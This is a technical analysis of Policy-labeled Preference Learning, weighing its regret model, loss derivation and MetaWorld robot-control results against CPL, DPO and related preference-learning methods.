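A label can't supply information about behaviour that isn't in the data, though. If no driver in the data brakes, the learner can find out that the shortcut is worse than the flat road for drivers who don't brake, but not how much reward braking would bring.

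### In what sense the older model assumes an optimal policy

Cho and colleagues write that existing methods often "misinterpret trajectories as being generated by an optimal policy", and in the slides for their conference talk they apply this to earlier RLHF methods and DPO in general. Taken literally, the claim is not true of the optimal-advantage model. If the model treated every visible action as optimal, every segment would have a regret of 0, and either segment in a comparison would have a 50% chance of being preferred. Instead, the model penalises each bad action in a segment. The identifiability proof by Knox and colleagues even requires data containing every possible segment, including the worst ones.

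The regret model assumes optimal behaviour only after the action being scored, even when the next action in the clip is a blunder, which then receives its own penalty. Chess programs grade games in much the same way. They compare each move with the best one available and assume the best play afterwards, even when grading a beginner. The assumption is a way of assigning blame to individual moves, not a prediction that the beginner will play well. The two versions of regret agree whenever the behaviour policy does act optimally after an action, however bad the action itself is.

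CPL doesn't need optimal policies to have produced all the preferred segments, although Cho and colleagues attribute this stronger assumption to it in an appendix. A preferred segment only has to be better than the one it was compared with. Suppose a driver can take the best route, a detour with a penalty of 4, or a track with a penalty of 6. Someone who compares the detour with the track will usually prefer the detour, even though taking it is a mistake. CPL then learns to rank the detour above the track, and it learns from other comparisons to rank the best route above both. The guarantee that Hejna and colleagues proved doesn't require the preferred behaviour to be optimal either.

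The criticism fits reward-based methods even less well. PEBBLE learns a reward function from comparisons and scores each clip by its partial return, which makes no assumption about any policy, yet Cho and colleagues list it among the methods that suffer from the mismatch. PEBBLE could still go wrong at the fork, because its score leaves out everything that happens after the clip, whether the driver is good or bad.

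### A judge who grades the decision

So far, the evaluator has judged each turn by what the actual driver would earn. Suppose the evaluator instead asks which turn was the better decision for someone who drives well from then on. This evaluator's scores, in the last column of the table, are a regret of 0 for turning toward s1 and 10 for turning toward s2, whoever is driving.

Every answer now favours s1, so the share q no longer matters. A learner without labels finds the right turn even if all the data come from the poor driver. The policies are as diverse as before, but the answers no longer conflict.

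With this evaluator, using the labels causes the error. A learner that scores by behaviour-policy regret predicts that the evaluator will dislike the poor driver's turn toward the shortcut, but the answers favour it by a margin of 10. Since the label records that this driver doesn't brake, the learner can fit the answers only by inferring that the shortcut is worth 20 without braking, and so that braking is unnecessary. Clips of the slope itself could show that braking matters, but then no single set of rewards would fit all the answers.

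Whether the likelihood is mismatched therefore depends on how the evaluator produced the preferences. The optimal-advantage score is wrong if the evaluator judges what this driver will achieve, while behaviour-policy regret is wrong if they judge whether the decision was good. This matters for the experiments by Cho and colleagues because their preference labels came from a program that used an expert policy's value estimates.

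Cho and colleagues say it is unclear how people arrive at their preferences, and CPL's results with human answers don't settle the question. The mismatch argument fits CPL's poor score on the mixed-stage Walker recordings but not its much better score on the equivalent Hopper recordings.

### Whose future the evaluator has in mind

Some evaluators are designed to grade by what a particular policy achieves. Kim and colleagues mention Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that grades an unfinished mathematical solution by having a language model complete it and measuring how often the final answer is correct. If a strong model completes the solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, the same unfinished solution gets two very different grades. The grade depends on the policy that finishes the solution, which may not be the one that began it, so a label recording which policy wrote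 the visible part could name the wrong one.

An evaluator watching a short clip usually has less information. They might know the driver from earlier clips or guess the driver's skill from the clip itself. Suppose a car wobbles once, which carries a penalty of 1, and the evaluator expects ten more wobbles after the clip ends. The evaluator may then mark the clip down by 11. A learner that uses optimal-advantage regret will treat 11 as the penalty for one wobble, and will accept a detour with a penalty of 5 to avoid it. A policy label would let the learner attribute 10 of the 11 to later driving. This distortion can occur even if everyone who sees the clip reacts in the same way.

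Some evidence suggests that people look ahead when they judge clips. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned from people's choices reflected what people expected to happen later as well as what the clip showed. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research on how people imagine future outcomes and compare events with what might have been. They also describe a pair of segments, one of which is on the best path. An evaluator who imagines a good continuation prefers that segment, while one who imagines a bad continuation may prefer the other. This example is an illustration rather than an experiment, and the psychological research concerns imagined outcomes in general, not whose behaviour people imagine after a clip ends.

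An evaluator may also imagine a policy that is neither optimal nor the one that acted. Marklund and Van Roy allow for this in their theory. They assume that the person imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and transition probabilities, which may both be wrong. For example, an evaluator might think that every driver forgets to brake three times out of four. This evaluator values the shortcut at 5, so they always prefer the flat road. Their answers are consistent and don't depend on who is driving, so labels that record the actual drivers can't correct the evaluator's mistake.

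Marklund and Van Roy's method could correct this error by attributing the preference for the flat road to low expectations of the shortcut. From longer clips that show the slope, it could learn that braking earns a reward of 20, then plan a route using the rewards alone. Under their assumptions, the imagined future changes the recovered rewards only by a constant.

But this protection depends on the evaluator imagining the same policy in every clip. Someone who expects careful driving after one clip and careless driving after another violates the assumption, and Cho and colleagues have exactly this kind of evaluator in mind. Their model can handle such a person only if the person's expectations match what the real driver would do. The formula that Kim and colleagues use has the same limitation, because it contains the policy that actually produced the behaviour, even though their argument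 is based on the future that people anticipate.

### How much of the run the clip shows

In the shortcut example, the two drivers make the same turn, and the clip ends before they behave differently. Suppose the clips run one step longer. The poor driver's clip now contains a good turn, with an optimal-advantage regret of 0, and a failure to brake, with a regret of 20. The flat-road clip contains a bad turn, with a regret of 10, and no further mistake. By total optimal-advantage regret, the flat road now ranks above the poor driver's shortcut, with 10 against 20. The optimal driver's shortcut still ranks above the flat road, with 0 against 10.

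Without policy labels, the learner has matched the preferences of an evaluator who judged each driver by their results. When the difference between the drivers is visible in the clip, it is a difference between actions, which the optimal advantage can score. Likelihood mismatch arises when the evaluator takes into account behaviour after the clip that the learner can't observe.

This can cause a large mismatch in practice. Cho and colleagues recorded robot runs of 250 steps and used 64-step segments, so each segment leaves out about three quarters of its run. In the delivery game, people saw only three moves. If a developer instead treats a whole chatbot answer as one action that ends the task, nothing follows the answer, so Q^π and Q* are equal and the two kinds of regret agree.

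A developer who keeps whole runs can also check what happened after each clip without storing a policy label, but a single run shows only what the policy did once. If a driver brakes half the time, one recording will suggest that they always or never brake, while a label gives the actual probability.

### When nothing depends on chance

In their published follow-up, Kim and colleagues limit the 2025 argument in one respect. They write that likelihood mismatch due to uncertain transitions doesn't arise when a language model writes text, because each new state is the old text with the new piece added. Taehyun Cho and Jungwoo Lee worked on both papers, so the follow-up isn't an independent reply.

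This is correct if likelihood mismatch means mistaking a difference between policies for luck in the environment. But the shortcut example did not depend on luck, and the learner still arrived at a score difference of −0.85 because the evaluator judged the same turn differently for different drivers. Knowing that the road is predictable would not have resolved the contradiction in the evaluator's answers.

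CPL learns action probabilities without a model of the transitions, so it treats contradictory answers as random errors by the evaluator rather than as effects of chance in the environment. Evaluations of text can also contradict each other. If one evaluation method completes an unfinished proof with a strong language model and another uses a weak one, their grades can conflict even though each piece of text follows predictably from the last.

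When outcomes depend on chance, policy labels solve only some of the problem. Suppose braking on the slope gives a reward of 100 one time in five and nothing otherwise. The shortcut is still worth 20 on average, and the optimal policy should take it. But an evaluator who judges by the result will prefer the flat road in four comparisons out of five. Even if a label correctly shows that the optimal policy was driving, the fitted score difference is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, because the evaluator judged the reward the driver happened to get rather than the expected reward that the label lets us calculate.

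## Measuring regret against the policy that acted

Cho and colleagues bring the behaviour policy into the preference model by changing one term in the regret of each action:

optimal-advantage regret = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

behaviour-policy regret = V*(s) − Q^π(s,a),

where π is the behaviour policy. The first score assumes optimal behaviour after the action, and the second assumes that π carries on. The gap between them is Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a), which is the cost of the mistakes π will make later. It is never negative.

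Over a whole segment, the scores treat mistakes differently:

| | Optimal-advantage regret | Behaviour-policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake inside the segment | Counts once | Counts once, and again at each earlier step to the extent that π was likely to make it |
| Mistake after the segment ends | Doesn't count | Counts at every step, to the extent that π is likely to make it |
| What the learner must know | The segment | The segment and π |

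Hejna and colleagues called the optimal-advantage score "regret". Cho and colleagues object that regret conventionally means the shortfall of a policy, and in their published abstract they describe it as "reflecting the efficiency of executed policies". A more important practical problem is that V* and Q^π both depend on a reward function the learner doesn't know. CPL avoided this problem by rewriting optimal advantages as log-probabilities. PPL needs a similar formula for the reward lost to later mistakes.

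### Adding up the cost of each step

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, drawing a single action from π instead of π* lowers expected return by α KL(π||π*). An agent that keeps using π incurs this loss again in every state it reaches.

Let Δ(s,a) stand for Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a). After taking action a, the agent arrives in a new state s′. Choosing from π there costs α KL(π||π*), and the chosen action a′ leaves a further gap of Δ(s′,a′). All of this happens one step later, so the discount factor γ applies:

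Δ(s,a) = γ E[α KL(π||π*) at s′ + Δ(s′,a′)],

where E is the average over what the environment and π might do. Replacing Δ(s′,a′) with the same expression, again and again, gives

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α E[γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + γ³ KL₃ + …].

KL₁ is the divergence between π and π* in the state one step after the action, KL₂ in the state after that, and so on. The average of the sum in brackets is the sequential KL divergence, D(π||π*; s,a). It has no term for the current state because the action there is already given.

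Cho and colleagues call this result the Policy Deviation Theorem. They prove it by showing that Q* − αD satisfies the equation that defines Q^π, and that this equation has only one solution. The optimal advantage equals α log π*(a|s), so the regret of an action becomes

behaviour-policy regret = −α log π*(a|s) + α D(π||π*; s,a).

We can check this with the shortcut example. With α = 1 and no discounting, a driver at the top of the slope earns 20 by braking and 0 by not braking, so the optimal policy fails to brake with probability about e^(−20). The poor driver never brakes, so the divergence there is log(1/e^(−20)) = 20. The optimal policy almost always turns toward the shortcut, so −log π* for that turn is nearly zero. The poor driver's regret for the turn is therefore about 20, the same figure as before, although the final formula contains no rewards. The optimal policy takes the flat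 road with probability about e^(−10), and no choices remain after that turn, so its regret is about 10.

For robots with continuous actions, π*(a|s) is a probability density and can exceed 1, so the formula can give a well-chosen action negative regret. For example, Cho and colleagues' offline robot policies sample each component of an action from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, and a density of about 1.8 at the centre. Negative regret causes no problem when comparing two segments of equal length, but it means that regret no longer has the fixed minimum of zero that Knox and colleagues used in their identifiability proof.

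### An earlier version of the identity

The central identity is older than its use in preference learning. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a version for states, which they called the soft suboptimality lemma. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) restates it. In the notation used here, it is

V*(s) − V^π(s) = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ d(x) α KL(π||π*) at x,

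where the sum runs over all states x, and d(x) is the share of its time that π spends in x when it starts from s, with later visits discounted. The definition of d contains a factor of 1 − γ, which cancels the fraction in front. The right-hand side is then the same sum of discounted divergences as before, except that it starts with the current state.

Suppose α = 1, γ = 0.9, and in every state π tosses a coin between two actions that the optimal policy chooses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each toss loses about 0.51, so V* − V^π is 0.51/0.1, or about 5.1. If the first action is given, the losses start one step later, so Q* − Q^π is 0.9 × 5.1, or about 4.6. The theorem of Cho and colleagues therefore follows from the lemma in one line.

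Mei and colleagues showed that when a policy gradient algorithm uses exact gradients, its remaining error relative to the best policy shrinks exponentially if the agent receives an entropy bonus, and only in proportion to 1/t after t updates if it doesn't. *Beyond Exact Gradients* uses the lemma to show that a policy with close to optimal value must also have close to optimal action probabilities, at least in states where the agent might start.

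Cho and colleagues compare their theorem with two 2024 results, by Omar Shaikh's and Yongcheng Zeng's teams. They point out that those proofs need a reference policy and cover only single-step tasks or text without random transitions. Mei and colleagues' 2020 lemma, which Cho and colleagues don't cite, already allowed random transitions and needed no reference policy, but their proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. The main new idea in 2025 was to use the identity as a preference score.

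### Why the score doesn't depend on the reward scale of each state

Many reward functions have the same optimal policy. Cho and colleagues call the set of all rewards that make π* optimal at temperature α an equivalence class, and they show that every member has the form

r(s,a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s) − γ E[β(s′)],

where β can be any function of the state alone. The corresponding action values are Q*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s). Since Q* − V* equals α log π*, β(s) is simply V*(s). Choosing β therefore means deciding how valuable each state is, without changing which actions are best in it. This is the reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, with Φ = −β.

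Suppose a state has two actions, which π* takes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Both lead to the same next state, and α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table shows the better action under two choices of β.

| | β = 0 in both states | β = 5 now, 10 next |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.11 | −4.11 |
| V* | 0 | 5 |
| Q* | −0.11 | 4.89 |
| V* − Q* | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The reward falls by 4, which could reverse a partial-return comparison with a segment from elsewhere. V* and Q* both rise by 5, so their difference stays the same. Q^π also rises by 5, because the gap between Q* and Q^π depends only on the two policies. Behaviour-policy regret is therefore the same for every reward in the class.

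The term −γ E[β(s′)] is essential because without it the agent would receive reward for being in certain states, and could take a different route to reach them. Cho and colleagues leave the term out in one passage of their appendix, where they write the reward as α log π(a|s) + β(s), but the loss they derive immediately afterwards includes it.

Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) presents the disappearance of β under regret as an advantage over DPO applied to sequences of actions. That method has to choose a value for β, usually zero, and the paper suggests that a better choice might make training less noisy. But optimal-advantage regret is −α log π*(a|s), which doesn't contain β either. The result is therefore a reason to prefer regret to reward, but not to prefer PPL to CPL. Eliminating β also doesn't remove the noise from estimating the sequential KL divergence from a few recorded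 steps.

### The loss and its two parts

To turn the score into a training loss, Cho and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy being trained, written π_θ here. Let π⁺ be the behaviour policy of the preferred segment and π⁻ that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(α(C + R)),

with

C = Σ log π_θ(a⁺|s⁺) − Σ log π_θ(a⁻|s⁻)

R = −Σ D(π⁺||π_θ; s⁺,a⁺) + Σ D(π⁻||π_θ; s⁻,a⁻).

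Each sum runs over the steps of a segment. C is the score difference that CPL uses, without discounting. R is the contrastive KL regularisation, which pulls the trained policy toward the behaviour policy of the preferred segment and away from that of the rejected segment.

Developers usually regularise a model by adding a penalty to the loss, where it applies throughout training. R is instead inside the logistic function, so it helps explain the person's choice, and its influence fades once the model gives that choice a high probability.

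R also does more than imitate the preferred driver. Suppose both segments pass through the same state, where the preferred driver brakes 60% of the time and the rejected driver 20%. If π_θ brakes with probability p, the two divergences in that state contribute

−KL(π⁺||π_θ) + KL(π⁻||π_θ) = (0.6 − 0.2) log[p/(1 − p)] + a constant.

This keeps rising as p approaches 1, so training pushes the policy to brake more often than either driver does. If the two drivers have the same policy, the contributions cancel in any state they share.

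In a corollary about preferred segments alone, Cho and colleagues instead conclude that regret-based learning works by aggregating the behaviour policies of those segments. They treat negative regret, α log π_θ − αD, as a reward and add the entropy term −α log π_θ. Only −αD remains, so the best policy has the smallest divergence from the preferred drivers. If half of them always brake in some state and the other half brake 40% of the time, that policy brakes 70% of the time. Aggregation describes imitation accurately, but the actual loss also contains the rejected segments, and the braking example shows how much they can change the result.

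PPL's theoretical guarantee is weaker than CPL's. If people's choices follow behaviour-policy regret exactly, the true π* reproduces every choice probability and so minimises the exact loss, but Cho and colleagues don't prove that it is the only policy that does. They say in their appendix that PPL is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy if that policy produced all the preferred segments, but that this condition rarely holds in practice. They recommend running new policies and collecting more comparisons for further improvement.

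### Turning the formula into an algorithm

PPL has four steps:

1. Draw two segments from the recorded behaviour.
2. Attach a policy label to each. If the behaviour policy's action probabilities are unknown, attach a pseudo-label, which treats the segment as the work of a policy that always takes the recorded action.
3. Ask which segment is better, and store the answer with the segments and labels.
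4. Adjust π_θ on batches of stored pairs to lower the loss.

Labels cost little when a developer runs the policies and can save their probabilities.

Calculating R exactly would take a lot of computation, because the program would have to run the behaviour policy from every step of both segments until the task ended. Two 64-step segments would have 128 starting points. To simplify the calculation, Cho and colleagues look only L steps ahead, ignore discounting within those steps, and use the rest of the recorded segment instead of running the policy again. They also divide the total by L to keep R on a similar scale to C.

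Since π⁺ produced the preferred segment, the recorded steps are a sample of what π⁺ does next. The sample makes π⁺ look slightly better than it is, because a segment is more likely to be preferred if π⁺'s later choices in it were good.

One more simplification replaces each divergence with a single log-ratio. For the preferred segment, the main text uses

−(1/L) Σ log[π⁺(a|s)/π_θ(a|s)],

with the sum running over the next L recorded steps. The rejected segment has the same expression with π⁻ and the opposite sign. In the appendix, Cho and colleagues instead write the full divergence, −(1/L) Σ KL(π⁺||π_θ), which averages over all the actions that π⁺ might have taken in each recorded state. They don't specify which form produced their results. (In the conference slides of Cho and colleagues, the log-ratios have the opposite signs, which would push the policy away from the preferred driver.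 This looks like a misprint, since the slides state the aim correctly.)

The two forms agree on average but can differ a lot for a single action. If π⁺ gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and π_θ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the full divergence is 0.51. The log-ratio is −0.59 if the driver took the first action and 1.61 if the driver took the second. For a robot whose actions vary around a central value, the full divergence pulls that centre toward the centre of the preferred driver's policy, while the log-ratio pulls it toward the action the driver took, including any random error.

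With pseudo-labels, the main term of the log-ratio disappears, since a policy that always takes the recorded action gives it a probability of 1. Only log π_θ remains. (For continuous actions, a policy with no spread has an infinite density at the recorded action, and the formula simply drops this infinite constant.)

### What the approximation does to the weights

The exact score counts some mistakes more than once. Suppose the shortcut clip runs one step longer and shows the poor driver turning toward the slope and then failing to brake. The turn has a behaviour-policy regret of 20 because the driver will fail to brake, and the failure to brake adds another 20, so the total is 40 although the driver lost only 20.

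The count therefore depends on when a mistake happens. For example, a driver in a three-step clip is certain to make one mistake, which lowers the return by 6, and otherwise drives perfectly. If the mistake comes on the first step, the total regret is 6. If it comes on the third, every step has a regret of 6 and the total is 18. Optimal-advantage regret is 6 in both cases.

Dividing by L reduces this effect. With pseudo-labels, PPL's score is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that π_θ gives to the recorded actions. Number the actions j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Action j has a weight of 1 from the CPL part, plus 1/L for every earlier step whose look-ahead reaches it. There are min(j, L) such steps, so its weight is

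1 + min(j, L)/L.

This assumes the look-ahead near the end of a segment uses only the remaining steps and still divides by L. The table compares these weights with those of CPL and those of an undiscounted look-ahead that runs to the end of the segment without dividing.

| Action j | CPL | PPL with L = 4 | Full look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
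| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 63 | 1 | 2 | 64 |

In a 64-step segment with L = 5, all but the first five actions have a weight of 2. The score is therefore almost exactly twice CPL's, and doubling the score has the same effect as doubling the temperature α. So PPL with pseudo-labels at α = 0.1 is nearly the same algorithm as CPL at α = 0.2, with somewhat less weight on the opening actions. Cho and colleagues list α = 0.1 for both algorithms. A comparison at that setting can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from that of a higher temperature. Running CPL at α = 0.2 as well would help separate the two.

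A larger L only spreads the rise in weight from 1 to 2 over more actions, without making the future count for more. Cho and colleagues tried L = 5, 10 and 20 in their online experiments, which used 32-step segments. The weights in such a segment add up to 61 with L = 5 and 53.5 with L = 20, compared with 32 for CPL.

### What the label contributes

True labels leave these weights unchanged if the program uses the log-ratio form. Training can change log π_θ, but log π⁺ and log π⁻ are fixed numbers in the record. They only add a fixed margin to each pair, which makes the person's choice easier or harder to explain.

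The two-step example used for CPL shows the effect. The trained policy gives the preferred actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rejected actions 0.4 and 0.2. With L = 1 and α = 1, the second action in each segment has a weight of 2, so the score difference is 2.24 before the margin is applied. The table adds three possible sets of labels for the second actions.

| Second action's probability under π⁺ and π⁻ | Score difference | Probability of the person's choice | Strength of the update |
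|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (pseudo-labels) | 2.24 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 3.34 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The strength of the update is 1 minus the predicted probability, and it multiplies every change that the pair makes to the policy. In all three cases the pair raises and lowers the same log-probabilities in the same proportions, but the update is about seven times stronger in the second row than in the third.

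This is not a mathematical error, because the recorded actions already come from the behaviour policies, so over many recordings they move π_θ in roughly the direction the full divergence would. But it limits what the label can add. On average, log π⁺(a|s) is the negative entropy of the preferred driver's policy, so the margin mainly reflects how predictable the two drivers are, not how skilled. If both choose actions from bell curves of the same width, the margin averages zero even if one is an expert and the other a beginner. Cho and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both the stronger and weaker policies that generated their mixed data. If that noise accounted for most of the variation in the actions, the margin carried little information about skill.

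Labels have more influence on the update in the full-divergence form, where π⁺ helps determine its direction. If the preferred driver brakes half the time and the clip shows braking, the log-ratio pushes the learned policy towards more braking, while the divergence from π⁺ pushes it towards braking with probability one half.

Neither form accounts for anything after the recorded segment, because both use the segment's own later steps as the continuation. In the original shortcut example, the clip shows a single turn and nothing after it, so R is empty and PPL gives the turn the same score as CPL. The algorithm then has the same contradictory answers and no more information to reconcile them, even if a label for the poor driver is available. For longer segments, the practical algorithm accounts for how the drivers differ in the recorded states, but not for what happens after the clip, which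 caused the mismatch.

### Whether CPL and DPO are special cases

Cho and colleagues write that PPL becomes CPL when L = 0. This is true if an algorithm with no look-ahead leaves out R, since the formula itself would divide by zero. But the change from L = 1 to L = 0 is abrupt. It roughly halves the score of a long segment, because the weights at L = 1 are still 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on.

They also say that PPL reduces to CPL if the optimal policy produced all the preferred segments. That condition isn't enough, because the rejected segments still contribute D(π⁻||π_θ). Even if an optimal policy produced both segments, that policy's divergence from π_θ is zero only once π_θ matches it. The two losses are the same throughout training only if the program treats π_θ as the behaviour policy of both segments.

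Another claim is that PPL becomes DPO if the reference policy π_ref produced the data. DPO scores each action by log[π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], so log π_θ has a weight of 1 and log π_ref a weight of −1 for every action. Setting π⁺ and π⁻ equal to π_ref in PPL's log-ratio form gives different weights. With L = 1, log π_θ has a weight of 1 for the first action and 2 for each later action, while log π_ref has a weight of 0 for the first action and −1 for each later action.

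The difference is clearest when a whole chatbot answer is treated as one action, the setting for which DPO was derived. No later actions follow, so π_ref drops out of PPL's score. Suppose π_θ gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, while π_ref gives them 0.8 and 0.2. PPL's score difference, with α = 1, is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. DPO's is log(0.6/0.8) − log(0.4/0.2), or about −0.98. The opposite signs mean that the two algorithms differ on which answer the trained policy currently favours. The score differences are equal only if π_ref gives both answers the same probability.

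The full-divergence form also differs from DPO and is closer to token-level DPO, a 2024 variant that Kim and colleagues describe as combining DPO's ratios with a sequential KL divergence between the trained and reference policies. DPO is based on a penalty of KL(π_θ||π_ref), whereas PPL's term would be KL(π_ref||π_θ), which usually has a different value.

Kim and colleagues state a different condition: according to them, DPO implicitly treats the learned policy as the source of the data. They bring in the reference policy through the training objective, which replaces log π_θ in the score with DPO's log-ratio. If the learned policy is the source of the data, the sequential KL divergence is zero and DPO's score remains. The two accounts agree at the start of training, when developers usually set π_θ equal to π_ref, and differ as soon as π_θ changes.

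## Results in simulated robot control

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the six MetaWorld robot-arm tasks that Hejna and colleagues had used for CPL. PPL beat CPL in nearly all the tests on new data, often by a wide margin. But most of that margin was present even when a single policy had produced all the behaviour, and likelihood mismatch can occur only with at least two policies.

### Four kinds of data

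For each task, Cho and colleagues trained an expert with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. The expert succeeded every time. They generated the behaviour for the comparisons with two weaker SAC policies. One succeeded in about 50% of its runs and the other in about 20%. Each run lasted 250 steps, and they added random noise to the actions.

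The runs were cut into 64-step segments, and the expert's critic estimated each segment's regret. In each pair, the segment with the lower estimate counted as preferred, so no person judged any segments.

The one-policy data came only from the 50% policy, and the mixed data came from both. Each kind had a dense and a sparse version, as in the CPL experiments.

PPL and CPL were compared with two baselines from those experiments, P-IQL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred segments. All methods except P-IQL spent the first 200,000 of their 500,000 training steps on imitation. PPL and CPL used the same temperature (α = 0.1) and gave rejected segments the same reduced weight (λ = 0.5).

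Cho and colleagues ran each algorithm four times and reported its best average success rate over a window of 200 test episodes. Choosing the best window hides any decline later in training.

### Where PPL won and where it didn't

The table shows success rates in percent for two of the tasks, along with the average over all six.

| Data | Task | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | Bin Picking | 39.7 | 62.0 | 22.7 | 83.5 |
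| | Door Open | 48.0 | 47.7 | 29.0 | 39.3 |
| | All six | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy, sparse | Bin Picking | 33.5 | 72.4 | 26.5 | 87.2 |
| | Door Open | 31.3 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 49.3 |
| | All six | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense | Bin Picking | 18.5 | 51.2 | 1.2 | 59.7 |
| | Door Open | 26.0 | 32.0 | 17.3 | 25.8 |
| | All six | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | Bin Picking | 12.2 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 83.8 |
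| | Door Open | 17.8 | 44.1 | 18.5 | 34.3 |
| | All six | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

The methods were compared on 24 combinations of six tasks and four data sets. PPL had the highest success rate in 14 of them, P-IQL in nine and SFT in one. PPL beat CPL in 22, and both exceptions were on Plate Slide with one-policy data.

PPL beat the other methods consistently on only three of the six tasks, although Cho and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms other methods". It won on all 12 data sets for Bin Picking, Button Press and Drawer Open, but on only two of the 12 for the other three tasks. Some of the wins are also uncertain. For Bin Picking with dense mixed data, PPL scored 59.7 ± 18.6 and P-IQL scored 51.2 ± 5.3, so four runs aren't enough to say which is better.

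On Door Open, PPL earned the highest return but had a fairly low success rate. Cho and colleagues blame this on an imprecise reward function that a policy can exploit without opening the door. The critic that labelled the comparisons learned from a reward of this kind, so a low success rate on this task may reflect the reward as much as how well an algorithm learned from the comparisons.

PPL used about 6.3% as many parameters as P-IQL, which trains networks for the reward, Q and V as well as the policy. PPL needs fewer parameters because it learns a policy directly. CPL does the same, so the smaller parameter count isn't evidence for behaviour-policy regret.

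Cho and colleagues also report that PPL, unlike the other algorithms, did better with sparse comparisons than with dense ones. They suggest that PPL benefits more from a wide range of states and actions than from repeated comparisons of the same segments. But P-IQL's average also rose with sparse comparisons, by 6.0 points on one-policy data and 5.5 on mixed data, compared with 3.5 and 8.7 for PPL, so wider coverage seems to help both algorithms.

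### The effect of mixing policies

Averaged over the dense and sparse versions, PPL led CPL by 19.0 points when one policy produced all the data and by 24.6 points when two did. If likelihood mismatch caused CPL's poor results, CPL should have roughly matched PPL on the one-policy data and fallen behind only on the two-policy data. Mixing the policies can account for at most 5.6 points of the 24.6-point lead.

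Even those 5.6 points are hard to interpret, because mixing also made the data worse. If the two policies supplied equal shares, the average success rate in the data would have fallen from 50% to about 35%. Every algorithm lost ground:

| Algorithm | Average loss from mixing, in points |
|---|---|
| CPL | 13.8 |
| SFT | 13.6 |
| P-IQL | 10.6 |
| PPL | 8.1 |

CPL lost almost exactly as much as SFT, which doesn't model regret and so can't be hurt by a mistaken model of it. PPL generally lost less than the other methods, although with dense data it lost 10.7 points, about the same as P-IQL's 10.4. A cleaner test would keep the average quality of the data fixed, for example by comparing data from one 50% policy with an equal mixture from a 20% policy and an 80% policy.

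### CPL on its original data

Cho and colleagues also reran CPL with Hejna and colleagues' own code and released data. The scores roughly matched the published ones, except on Plate Slide, where CPL with dense comparisons reached 45.3% rather than the published 61.1%.

PPL and CPL performed about equally on these data. With dense comparisons, PPL averaged 65.0% over the six tasks and CPL averaged 64.0%. With sparse comparisons, the averages were 63.1% and 61.9%. Each algorithm was ahead in six of the 12 combinations of task and comparison density. PPL's small lead with sparse comparisons depends on Bin Picking, where CPL's four runs varied widely (69.1 ± 21.4).

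The original data also came from policies that succeeded about half the time, so they should resemble the new one-policy data. The results were very different, as the success rates with dense comparisons show:

| Task | CPL, original data | CPL, new data | PPL, original data | PPL, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 76.0 | 22.7 | 77.7 | 83.5 |
| Button Press | 24.9 | 64.3 | 30.2 | 79.8 |
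| Door Open | 75.5 | 29.0 | 76.7 | 39.3 |
| Drawer Open | 87.6 | 54.0 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| Plate Slide | 45.3 | 65.5 | 41.7 | 64.7 |
| Sweep Into | 74.5 | 69.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that CPL's performance varies a lot between data sets while PPL's is robust. But PPL's score rose by almost 50 points on Button Press and fell by 37 on Door Open. On five of the six tasks, the two algorithms' scores rose or fell together. On the sixth, Bin Picking, CPL's score fell sharply while PPL's rose slightly. This task accounts for more than half of PPL's total lead over CPL on the new dense one-policy data. The average lead on the other five tasks is 8.6 points.

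### What could have hurt CPL

CPL did worse than SFT in 21 of the 24 new cells. SFT learns only from the preferred segments, so in those cells ignoring the rejected segments worked better than using CPL to learn from both. CPL's 22.7% success rate on Bin Picking is also well below that of the policy that supplied the data. This looks like a training failure, and several things had changed since the original experiments.

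One difference is that the code from Hejna and colleagues removed the steps after a success, so that they wouldn't dominate the data, while Cho and colleagues kept them. Suppose a run succeeds after 100 of its 250 steps. A 64-step segment can start at any of 187 points in the run, and 87 of those come after the success. In those 87 segments the arm has already completed the task, so a policy can learn little from them about how to do it. This could explain why the scores of both algorithms changed so much, but not why CPL's fell further.

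The labels may also be noisier, because Cho and colleagues skipped a step. Hejna and colleagues had added the recorded runs to the critic's training data and retrained it to make its estimates more accurate. Cho and colleagues rightly point out that every algorithm learned from the same labels, but some algorithms may tolerate wrong labels better than others.

A third change was in the dropout rate. An appendix to the PPL paper says that only the data changed, but the table of settings gives a rate of 0.25 for the CPL rerun and 0 for the new experiments. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its data. CPL therefore lost this protection in the same experiments that used new data and possibly noisier labels. PPL's good results without dropout don't show that CPL can also do well without it.

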